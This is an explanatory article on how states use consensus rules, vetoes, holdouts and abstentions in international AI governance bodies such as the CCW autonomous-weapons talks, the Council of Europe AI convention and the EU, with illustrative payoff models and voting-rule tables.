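# Holdout and veto strategies in consensus-based AI governance bodies

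## Consensus, vetoes and abstentions in today's AI bodies

Many international bodies that deal with artificial intelligence decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no member formally objects. The rule lets rival governments join the same body, since none of them can be outvoted, but it also lets any one of them block a proposal that all the others support. A government that dislikes a measure can decline to back it and wait, keeping its seat and its power to block, without having to argue very hard.

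Holdouts and vetoes have a long record in older fields such as arms control but a short one in AI, because the AI bodies are young and mostly weak. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments have so far produced soft law on AI, meaning commitments without legal force. They also keep the decisive say over agendas and negotiations, even where companies and civil society take part. No international body yet has binding powers to inspect the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, so evidence on how one member can disable an inspectorate has to come from other fields. The AI bodies do show which voting rules governments have chosen and how governments behave under them while the stakes are still fairly low.

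### How one state stops ten

Suppose a council of ten states is considering a proposal to require every member to admit inspectors to its largest data centres. Eight states favour it, one opposes it and one is unsure.

If eight of nine states vote for a proposal and one votes against, it passes under majority voting or a two-thirds requirement, and the ninth state has to accept the result. It fails under unanimity, a voting rule that lets one vote against defeat a proposal. Under consensus, no votes are counted. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the proposal passes. If the ninth state objects, the proposal fails, at least for that session.

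The unsure state abstains: it takes part in the decision without voting for or against. That does no damage here. If the ninth state abstained as well, the proposal would pass under every one of these rules with only eight states behind it. (Some other rules, such as those that demand a share of the whole membership, are harder on abstentions.)

A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision. Sometimes a treaty grants it, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. In the AI bodies it usually results from the consensus requirement, so every member has one. Consensus and unanimity both let a determined objector block a decision, but under consensus a lukewarm government can also let a text through by staying silent, without endorsing it. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding text of the UN's AI forum, *Terms of reference and modalities for the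 establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote, so the record does not show which governments wanted it.

A holdout is a member that withholds agreement in order to gain a concession, a delay or an exemption. For instance, the ninth state might signal that it would accept inspectors if they stayed away from two particular sites.

### Hold-outs, opponents and free riders

From outside, a holdout can look just like a state that wants no rule at all, or one that wants the rule for everybody else. Made-up numbers help to distinguish the three. Suppose that inspections in all ten states bring each state a benefit of 5, in any unit, and that admitting inspectors places a burden of 2 on each state. An ordinary member then has a net gain of 3 with the measure and 0 without it.

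The hold-out is an ordinary member that would rather have the measure than not. It objects because the other nine also want the measure, and it thinks they will give it something in return for its consent. If they refuse and it believes they mean it, it should give in, because it gets 3 with the measure and 0 without it.

The opponent faces different losses. Perhaps inspectors would happen to find a weapons programme, so that it loses 9 by letting them in and the measure leaves it 4 worse off overall. It prefers the default, which is whatever applies if the members reach no decision. In this council the default is no inspections, so the opponent gets the outcome it prefers by doing nothing. It will agree only if it receives compensation worth more than 4 or if the text is weakened so much that it no longer matters.

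The free rider wants the other nine to admit inspectors, and hopes to get most of the 5 without giving up the 2. It has no reason to block anything, so it votes yes or abstains, then claims that its own data centres are not ready for inspection. If it demands an exemption in return for its consent, it becomes a hold-out, so the categories overlap.

Governments do not publish the minimum terms they would accept, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a hold-out from a committed opponent. In November 2026 the parties to the UN's weapons convention agreed on a new mandate for their talks on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" until the others settled for "develop". A state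 that trades its consent for a softer verb is behaving like a hold-out, but a state that opposes every binding rule could accept the same verb, because it commits nobody to anything. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant, and an outsider can't safely conclude much more than that.

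The difference affects which tactics can secure a decision. A concession can win over a hold-out, but an opponent will accept it and object again. Neither concessions nor pressure over the vote will do much about a free rider, who isn't blocking the decision.

### The bodies and their rules

Governments deal with AI in many institutions. The oldest forum with real negotiations is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. It has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and an expert group on autonomous weapons. One of the newest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analyzed that agreement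 article by article.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, issued AI principles in 2019 and now hosts the Global Partnership on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a convention on AI. The EU's AI Board brings together the member states under the AI Act. SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, writes technical standards for AI.

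| Body | Members | What it can do | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to the convention | Develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature | Consensus |
| WAICO | 29 original signatories | Coordinate policy, standards and capacity-building for civilian AI | Consensus, with a fallback vote at two thirds |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with other stakeholders taking part | Discuss; the co-chairs write a summary | No decision to take at the first session; "common understandings" due from the second |
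| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in their personal capacity | Publish one non-prescriptive report a year | The resolution sets no voting rule |
| OECD and its AI partnership | OECD members; the partnership adds some other states | The OECD can adopt binding decisions, but its AI principles are a recommendation | Mutual agreement in the OECD's council, where an abstaining member stays unbound |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Impose legal duties on its parties, once in force | Consensus on rules of procedure; every party must accept an amendment |
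| EU AI Board | 27 EU member states | Advise the European Commission and the member states | Two-thirds majority for its own rules of procedure |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Publish voluntary standards | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |

Most of these bodies cannot bind anyone. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the weapons group has two years to develop an instrument and may recommend that it become a binding protocol. A protocol would bind only the states that consented to it. The AI Board gives advice, while the Commission and national authorities enforce the AI Act. An ISO/IEC standard has no legal force unless a law or contract requires it. Magliveras lists WAICO's functions as matching supply with demand, aligning strategies and sharing best practice. Magliveras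 thinks WAICO could also issue legally binding principles without a further treaty, but it has not done so.

The OECD could adopt binding AI rules for its members but has chosen to make recommendations. That leaves the Council of Europe's convention as the only text on the list that imposes AI-specific legal duties on states, and it is not yet in force.

The last two columns show that SC 42 and the AI Board, which can act without everyone's agreement, produce voluntary standards and advice. Where binding law is involved, one member can block a decision. This is true of the weapons convention, the OECD's council and amendments to the Council of Europe's treaty. WAICO would break this pattern if its members ever used their fallback vote to adopt binding rules. Eight rows can't prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if governments give up a veto only where losing a vote does them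 little harm.

The standards organisations also say that they work by consensus, but their directives define it as the absence of sustained opposition on important points from any significant interest, and add that it need not mean unanimity. A lone objector in SC 42 can therefore lose. In the weapons convention, by contrast, all 128 parties must agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

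### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 when Albania signed in June. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 according to a Council of Europe notice (2026).

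The Council of Europe's convention (Council of Europe, 2024) enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, ratify it. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

No single signatory can prevent this, but each can delay ratification, and so far all of them have. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. By signing, a government can already claim to support the world's first binding AI treaty, while most of the obligations start with ratification. This is close to free riding, because the government can improve its reputation before taking on most of the obligations.

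Signing a treaty without ratifying it is not a pure case of holding out, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Delay can also have routine causes, such as parliamentary approval, consultation between ministries and checks against domestic law. Portfolio adds that states may have a strategic reason to delay, since entry into force would set up a conference of the parties, which would monitor implementation and could slowly build shared expectations of what members owe. Two years without ratification is consistent with either explanation.

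Once the convention is in force, a reluctant party can hold out at several points, the first of which is the adoption of the rules of procedure. The conference of the parties must adopt these rules by consensus within twelve months, and the article does not say what happens if the parties cannot agree. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, but the conference decides the format and process of those reports in accordance with its rules of procedure. A party that disliked scrutiny could therefore object to the rules and leave the reporting system incomplete, although it would still have to report.

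The EU intends to seek 27 votes in the conference, one for each member state, according to an EU text that EU Monitor reproduces. Any other party can withhold its consent to the rules until it gets something in return for those votes.

Amendments are harder still. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, must first approve an amendment, which then takes effect thirty days after all parties have notified their acceptance. Any party can therefore veto an amendment by not responding, even if all the others accept it. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in drafting the convention also needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties before it can be invited to join.

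There is little shared oversight for a holdout to disable. The conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors. Each party sets up its own mechanism to oversee compliance at home.

The convention already contains many of the exemptions a government might bargain for. It leaves out national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. Parties also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures".

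### A forum with nothing to veto

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids vetoes because it decides very little. Under a General Assembly resolution, it meets once a year for up to two days, covers only non-military AI, and ends with a summary that two co-chairs draft. The resolution does not ask states to approve the summary, so the chair never calls for objections and governments have no decision to block.

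The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

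Human rights are a good example of what this format makes possible. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the statements that governments made in Geneva. The one from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, contains no reference to human rights, and neither do those of Türkiye and Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Had these governments needed to agree on a sentence, somebody would probably have had to pay for it. The co-chairs could simply write the protection of human rights into their list of recurring themes. (Leaving a phrase out of a speech is not the same as objecting to it, so it might have survived a negotiation too. Nobody had to find out.)

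The drawback is that the summary commits no one. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs, two ambassadors, "observed" four areas of emerging convergence, which means they reported what they had heard. A government can ignore any paragraph it disagrees with, and other governments cannot later hold it to the text, because it never agreed to any. The co-chairs also could not report convergence on oversight that hardly anyone had proposed. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

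The Scientific Panel makes the same trade-off, but with experts instead of ambassadors. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appoints the members, but the resolution gives governments no vote on what they write. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

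In return, the AI panel's report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The preliminary report could warn, as EIN Presswire notes, that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, but telling governments how to respond is outside the panel's remit.

Vetoes may return in 2027. The resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. It doesn't specify a decision rule, but if the co-chairs follow UN habit and seek consensus, any government will be able to block the text. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the universal membership that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

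The written submissions before the first Dialogue give some idea of where the lowest common denominator lies. According to EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Only governments will decide what is agreed. EJIL: Talk! also expects that the Dialogue might deliver commitments on just one theme, access to AI technology. A text about access and training therefore looks likelier than one about limits on developers, whether or not any government holds out.

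The common understandings will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. It can decide this by vote, so no single state can veto their continuation.

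## What an abstention does under different voting rules

In the ten-member council, the unsure state's abstention did not block the proposal, and most unanimity rules treat abstentions the same way. It is therefore puzzling that an abstaining member could stall an international body, since a government that wants to keep inspectors out can vote no, and abstaining apparently lets them in.

The word "abstention" covers three privileges, and a voting rule can grant one of them without the others:

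- The decision does not bind the member. A right of this kind is an opt-out.
- The member does not stop the decision, so it can register doubt while the others go ahead.
- The member keeps its power to stop the next decision.

Governments wrote the rules below for security, economic and foreign policy, and the cases come from those fields too. But the OECD's council would use its ordinary rule for any binding decision on AI.

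### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent. For decisions on anything other than procedure, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter (*Chapter V*) requires "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Taken literally, this makes a permanent member's abstention a veto, because a state that abstains has not concurred.

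*Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces how the Council came to apply the clause differently. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments drafted the Charter, the future permanent members gave the impression that all five would have to vote yes, though in private they had not settled the matter. In April 1946 the Soviet representative said that a Soviet vote against a draft on Spain would prevent its adoption, and abstained instead. The Council declared the draft adopted. The next year the United Kingdom abstained on Indonesia and asked the other members not to treat this as a veto. The Council's president, who represented Syria, replied that abstentions were already understood not to be vetoes, and no member disagreed.

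South Africa later tried to revive the literal reading. When the Council asked the International Court of Justice about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, citing the Council's long and uniform practice, and held that to block a resolution "a permanent member has only to cast a negative vote".

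A UN Security Council resolution can pass without any permanent member's support. In December 1973 the Council adopted resolution 344, on a Middle East conference, with ten votes in favour, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote. In January 2020 France was the only permanent member to vote for resolution 2504, which kept two crossing points open for aid into Syria.

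Enough abstentions can still defeat a resolution, which needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members. If seven members abstain, at most eight can vote in favor, so seven is the Council's blocking minority, the smallest group that can defeat a proposal without a veto. Sievers and Daws list a 1993 draft on Bosnia and Herzegovina that got too few votes after four permanent members abstained.

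A permanent member that abstains is still bound by the Council's decision, because all UN members agree in the Charter to carry out those decisions. But it can still veto the next resolution, and many Council measures expire unless a new resolution renews them. Resolution 2504 extended an earlier authorisation, and any of the four abstainers could have ended the aid crossings by voting no.

### The OECD and the EU

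Under Article 6 of the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, OECD decisions need the mutual agreement of all members, but an abstention does not invalidate a decision. The decision then applies to the other members and not to the abstainer. Article 6 does not require the abstainer to make a formal declaration or to refrain from obstructing the other members.

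Suppose the OECD adopted binding audits of large AI models. A member could abstain and stay exempt, and nothing in Article 6 would take away its vote on later decisions about the audits. If most of the big developers were in that country, the decision would bind the other members but exempt the state it was mainly meant to cover.

The EU has two kinds of abstention, and the ordinary kind works much as it does in the Security Council. Under Article 238(4) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), abstentions by members "present in person or represented" do not prevent the Council of national ministers from adopting acts that require unanimity. A member that abstains must still apply the act.

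Constructive abstention exists only in foreign and security policy, under Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union, so governments cannot use it for legislation. A state that abstains and makes a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must refrain from any action likely to conflict with or impede Union action based on it. The other states must respect its position.

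The treaty also limits how many states can do this at once. If the states making such declarations amount to at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population, the decision fails. With 27 members, that means nine states. Germany, France and Italy have well over a third of the population between them, but as three states they could not stop a decision this way. (Any one of them could simply vote no.)

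Bartoloni (2022), in *Simple abstention and constructive abstention in context of international economic sanctions*, explains that constructive abstention is meant to let a government stay out of an action while the others proceed. Without this option, a government unwilling to commit itself may see no alternative to voting against the action, which stops everybody.

There is also a theoretical case for abstention. The World Economic Forum (2015), drawing on a 1998 model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, points out that if members can express doubt only by blocking a proposal, they will tend to keep mild doubts to themselves. In the model, a jury that must convict unanimously is more likely to convict an innocent defendant than one that decides by majority. Each juror reasons that their vote matters only if all the others voted guilty, and takes that as evidence of guilt. The model is about people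 who want the same outcome but have different information, which describes a jury better than a council of rival governments. It still gives a reason to offer members an option between yes and no.

### Constructive abstention in practice

EU governments have rarely used constructive abstention. Euronews (2026) counted two uses by April 2026, but it left out an abstention by Hungary in 2024, so there have been at least three.

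In 2008 Cyprus abstained on the launch of EULEX Kosovo, an EU mission to support the police and courts there. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) found that the abstention helped the mission deploy but exposed divisions among the member states and further strained the mission's resources. According to the study, a majority vote might have launched the mission just as fast and would have left the same divisions.

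In 2022 Ireland, Austria and Malta abstained when the EU agreed to supply Ukraine with lethal weapons through the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget. Member states pay into it in proportion to national income. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/509* (2021), which set up the fund, frees such an abstainer from paying for the weapons but makes it pay correspondingly more towards other assistance. If a state with 3% of the EU's income abstains on a €100 million weapons package, it saves €3 million on the weapons but owes an extra €3 million for other assistance, such as medical equipment. A state can therefore abstain on principle but saves no money by doing so, which leaves little room for free riding. However, less money is available for weapons than if every state had contributed.

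Hungary lost its vote on a later decision because it had abstained on an earlier one. According to the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026), EU ministers took two decisions on 21 May 2024 about the profits from frozen Russian assets. Hungary voted for the decision setting rules for directing the profits to Ukraine and constructively abstained on the one allocating the money. A month later, the facility's committee had to approve spending the first instalment on the Ukrainian armed forces.

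Under the facility's rules, only the states that contribute to a measure are members of its committee. They decide by unanimity, and other states may attend but not vote. The committee found that Hungary could not vote in June because it had abstained in May. European Pravda's *Orbán fights for a veto* (2025) reports that the committee also kept Hungary out of a February 2025 vote on almost all of the second instalment.

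Hungary went to court over both votes. In its complaint about the 2025 decision, it argued that it had lost its right to vote "unjustifiably and without a legal basis" (Euronews, 2025). The argument has some force, because the money came from profits on Russian assets rather than from national treasuries, and so it isn't obvious what separates a contributor from a non-contributor.

On 9 September 2026 the General Court dismissed the case about the June 2024 vote without deciding whether the exclusion was lawful. It said it lacked jurisdiction because the spending decision involved political and strategic choices in foreign policy. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban era attempt to block funds*, an EU spokesperson said the ruling leaves the support already granted to Ukraine intact. The same limit on jurisdiction probably also weakens the duty not to impede the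 others, since a government trying to enforce that duty in court would often be asking judges to review foreign policy.

### Counting abstentions and absences

Under majority rules, the effect of an abstention depends on whether the required majority is a share of the members voting or of all members. The United Nations Charter uses both rules. The General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting", and it treats members that abstain as not voting, so their abstentions don't affect the result. To adopt an amendment to the Charter, however, the Assembly needs two thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

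The Assembly has 193 members. If 100 vote yes, 33 vote no and 60 abstain, an important resolution passes with 75% of the votes cast. An amendment to the Charter needs 129 votes in favour, so the same vote would leave it 29 short.

The EU's qualified majority is also measured against the whole membership. According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*, at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. An abstention therefore hurts a proposal as much as a no, yet governments treat the two differently. Von Ondarza (2026), in *A year of Council votes*, counted 97 public votes in the Council between July 2025 and July 2026. The ministers were unanimous in 52, and in another 19 some states abstained but none voted against. The count leaves out votes held in private. The Council seldom votes before it is sure of the result, so a government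 can often abstain as a mild protest without affecting the outcome.

Some unanimity rules also require a minimum level of support. In the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), *Article 28* lets a decision pass despite abstentions only if at least three quarters of the member states vote in favour. A state that does not take part in the vote counts as abstaining.

Suppose that in the council of ten, seven states vote for inspections, one votes against and two abstain. In the last column of the table, the opponent also abstains.

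| Rule | What the proposal needs | Seven for, one against, two abstaining | Seven for, three abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, present and voting | 6 of the 8 votes cast, or 5 of 7 | Passes | Passes |
| Three quarters, present and voting | 6 of the 8 votes cast, or 6 of 7 | Passes | Passes |
| Simple majority of all members | 6 votes | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds of all members | 7 votes | Passes with none to spare | Passes with none to spare |
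| Three quarters of all members | 8 votes | Fails | Fails |
| Security Council model, scaled to ten | 6 votes and no veto | Fails only if the opponent has a permanent seat | Passes and binds all ten |
| EU unanimity with ordinary abstention | No vote against | Fails | Passes and binds all ten |
| EU constructive abstention | No vote against, and declared abstainers below the one-third limit | Fails | Passes; the three need not apply it |
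| OECD | No vote against | Fails | Passes and binds seven |
| CARICOM | No vote against, and 8 votes in favour | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails if the opponent objects | Passes |

The two abstainers affect the outcome in only two rows. Under a three-quarters majority of all members, the proposal would pass if either of them voted yes. Under the CARICOM rule, it would pass only if the opponent backed down and one of the abstainers then voted yes. In the other rows where the proposal fails, the lone opponent blocks it.

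Staying away is a different tactic from abstaining, because an abstainer counts towards the quorum, the number of members who must be present for a vote to take place. EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority* gives the quorum for the EU's heads of government as two thirds of the member states, which would be seven in the council of ten. If the opponent and both abstainers walked out, the remaining seven could still vote, but if a fourth state joined them, there would be no vote. EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* gives the quorum for EU ministers as a majority of the states, so five of the ten would have to leave to prevent a vote.

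A single state that walks out of a consensus meeting usually just gives up its chance to object. In December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room while the other EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. Hungary kept its veto over the later steps because the Council of the European Union lists EU membership among the matters that require unanimity.

### What the abstainer can still block

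An abstaining member gets its power from later votes. After a body makes a decision, it usually has to make several more before anything happens, and the member that let the first one pass may be able to block the later ones.

The EU's loan to Ukraine shows this, although the states that stayed out used a different procedure. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly and lend it to Ukraine over two years. European Pravda's *Hungary and Slovakia refuse to sign EU summit conclusions on Ukraine* (2025) reports that Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia secured a promise that they would owe nothing. The others went ahead through enhanced cooperation, which lets a group of member states use the EU's institutions without the rest. *Council agrees position on legal framework*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms that the three states' budget contributions would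 not change. Hungary therefore opted out of the loan but let it proceed.

But the EU budget was to guarantee the loan, which required an amendment to the EU's long-term budget, and all 27 states have to agree to that. On 24 February 2026, ministers approved two of the three necessary acts, but Hungary blocked the budget amendment (Vysotska and Protz, 2026, *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan*). This held up the entire loan, even though Hungary had no share in it.

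Hungary lifted its veto in April. Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) connects the dispute to the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia and had been down for nearly three months. Orbán accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs on purpose, which Ukraine's president denied. The oil was flowing again by the time the loan went through, so Hungary looks like a holdout that got what it wanted. However, Orbán had just lost an election, and it's hard to tell how much each factor mattered. The block lasted about two months, but the first payment had not been due until early in the second quarter, so the delay may have been modest.

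Hungary kept its power over the loan but lost its power in the Peace Facility because different groups of states took the follow-up decisions. Only contributors vote on a measure in the facility's committee, while every member state votes on the long-term budget. A state can therefore opt out of paying for something and keep its veto over it, as long as every member state votes on the next decision.

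In September 2026 eleven EU states, including France and Germany, circulated a paper on vetoes in foreign policy. Pala (2026), in *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction*, reports that they asked for more constructive abstention and for governments to stop blocking decisions over unrelated matters. They need both, because more constructive abstention would not have prevented the February veto. Hungary was already outside the loan when it cast that veto.

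An AI inspectorate would need follow-up decisions of the same kind. Suppose the council of ten adopts inspections while the unsure state abstains. The members still have to agree on what the inspectors may open and copy, approve their budget and appoint a leader. A few years later they may want to amend the agreement to cover new kinds of data centre. If each of these steps requires unanimity, the abstainer can veto any of them.

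Amendments can be especially vulnerable to holdouts because they often need ratification as well as a vote. Changes to the UN Charter take effect only once all five permanent members have ratified them, so a permanent member could abstain when the Assembly votes on an amendment and then stop it by never ratifying. Every party to the Council of Europe's AI convention will be able to do the same. If the council of ten had copied the OECD's rule on abstention, the unsure state could block the inspectors' budget while its own data centres stayed closed to them.

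## Why a member stays in, abstains and keeps its veto

A state that can stay exempt from inspections and still vote on the inspectors' budget has little reason to give up either privilege. Made-up payoffs for H, one member of the council of ten, show why it would abstain and when it would veto instead.

### H's four choices

Suppose H gains 3 if the other nine admit inspectors, because their data centres become safer. H would lose 5 by admitting inspectors to its own data centres, perhaps because it has more secrets to protect. If it left the council, it would lose 4 in standing and influence. The other nine want the measure enough to go ahead without H, as long as H doesn't object.

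| H's choice | What happens | H's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Support | All ten admit inspectors | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Abstain, with an opt-out | Nine admit inspectors and H does not | 3 |
| Veto | Nobody admits inspectors | 0 |
| Leave | Nine admit inspectors, with H outside the council | 3 − 4 = −1 |

H abstains because it then gets the whole benefit and gives up nothing. Abstaining is more appealing than the table shows, because H also keeps its veto over later decisions, which it would lose by leaving.

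Leaving is a poor option for H even when it would lose little by doing so. H would rather leave than support the measure if leaving lowered its payoff by less than 5, and would rather leave than veto if the loss were less than 3. But H would prefer leaving to abstaining only if it were better off outside the council. So as long as H has an opt-out, the other members needn't take its threat to leave very seriously.

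This result depends on the opt-out. If abstaining bound the abstainer, as ordinary abstention does in the EU, H would get −2 from abstaining, the same as from supporting the measure. H would then veto it, and the nine would have no inspections.

An opt-out can therefore save a measure, as long as few members are like H. If all ten had H's payoffs, all would abstain, none would admit an inspector and each would get 0. The EU's one-third limit on constructive abstention guards against a similar outcome.

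### When the others need H

Now suppose H is a leading AI developer. Each of the other nine members loses 4 by complying. Each gains 6 if H complies too, but only 3 if H doesn't, because much of the danger comes from H's labs.

Without H, each of the nine would be 1 worse off than with no agreement, so they give up on the agreement. The opt-out no longer helps anyone. If H abstains, it gets 0 instead of 3, because there is no agreement for it to benefit from.

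If H complies, each of the other nine gains 2, for a total of 18, while H loses 2. Any compensation to H worth between 2 and 18 therefore leaves everyone better off than with no agreement. This could be money, computer chips, a trade concession or gentler inspections.

H can argue over the price for years without losing anything it has today. (It does forgo the payment in the meantime. If the figures are yearly and the two sides would eventually settle on 10, each year of haggling deprives H of 8 and the nine of 8 between them. But the nine proposed inspections because something worried them, and they have to live with it while they wait.)

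This version of H is part opponent and part hold-out. Like an opponent, it prefers no agreement to inspections without payment, but the other nine members can easily cover its loss. If it would accept 3 and demands 12, it is holding out for the difference. If compliance cost it 25 instead of 5, it would lose 22 by joining, more than the other nine could pay, so no payment would make a deal worthwhile for both sides.

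### The final offer

The numbers leave 16 to divide but don't determine who gets it. That depends partly on who can make a final offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this problem in local referendums on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget applies, which the official doesn't control. In Oregon, the law based it on each school district's spending in 1916.

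A voter who would most like to spend 100, and who dislikes overspending as much as underspending, will accept any budget up to 120 if the fall-back is 80. If the fall-back is zero, the same voter will accept anything up to 200, because even a bloated school budget is better than no school. An official who wants to spend as much as possible therefore gains most when the fall-back is worst for the voter.

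If the nine could make H a single, final offer, they would offer slightly more than 2 and H would take it. If H could make the only offer, it would ask for slightly less than 18. Romer and Rosenthal note that their voters cannot hold out for a better proposal, since only the official can make one. But a consensus body usually meets again next year, so H can refuse a draft and wait for another. H is also comfortable without an agreement, so the nine have little to threaten it with.

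### The least enthusiastic member

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The article is about national politics, where presidents, chambers of parliament and coalition parties can all be veto players. Tsebelis argues that policy change becomes harder as veto players grow in number, move further apart in their positions and become more united internally. A divided parliament can be more open to change than a united one because it contains more possible majorities.

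Under consensus, every member is a veto player, so a new member can lower the maximum that the council can agree on but never raise it. Suppose each state in the council would accept inspections up to some number of days a year rather than have none, and the lowest of these limits is 20. If an eleventh state joins with a limit of 50, the council can still agree on at most 20 days. If it joins with a limit of 5, the council can agree on at most 5.

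In a 1980 book on fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal stated a law that collective action is limited to "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). The law applies where all significant parties have to agree and they consider the measure only on its own merits.

Underdal's law covers measures considered only on their merits, which excludes payments. So it predicts no inspections in the example with H as a developer, even though the nine could pay H nine times what it would lose. Underdal accepted that arguments, side payments and pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party.

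In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal parties, which the others can't do without, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which entered into force although the United States rejected it. H is pivotal as a developer because the other nine would each lose 1 by going ahead without it. If each would gain even a little, H's refusal would no longer stop them from making a separate agreement, as the Kyoto parties did.

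The law also assumes that without a deal each state acts on its own. If a common measure already exists, unanimity can protect it. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions, but once they were in force, any permanent member could also keep them in force by vetoing the new decision needed to lift them. Frontier AI has no international inspections to protect, so for now unanimity favors the least ambitious member.

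The order of votes can matter too. Suppose two states both prefer any audits to none, but one wants strict audits and the other wants light ones. If the chair puts the strict text first, the state that wants light audits vetoes it, knowing that the other will accept the light text next. Reversing the order produces strict audits. Hovi and Sprinz use this to show that the most ambitious proposal can win even under unanimity, provided neither state can reopen the agenda.

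The conditions for Underdal's law are common. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity and consensus accounted for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that governments used in practice.

### Secret prices

So far we have assumed that the nine know H would accept 2. In reality only H knows this, and it has a reason to name a higher figure. The problem gets worse when there are many members and only each member knows what it would accept.

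*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) analyses a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each participant privately knows what a yes is worth to it, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the probability that the participants agree on a yes that would benefit them as a group approaches zero as their number grows. This can happen even if they all know that a yes would be best overall.

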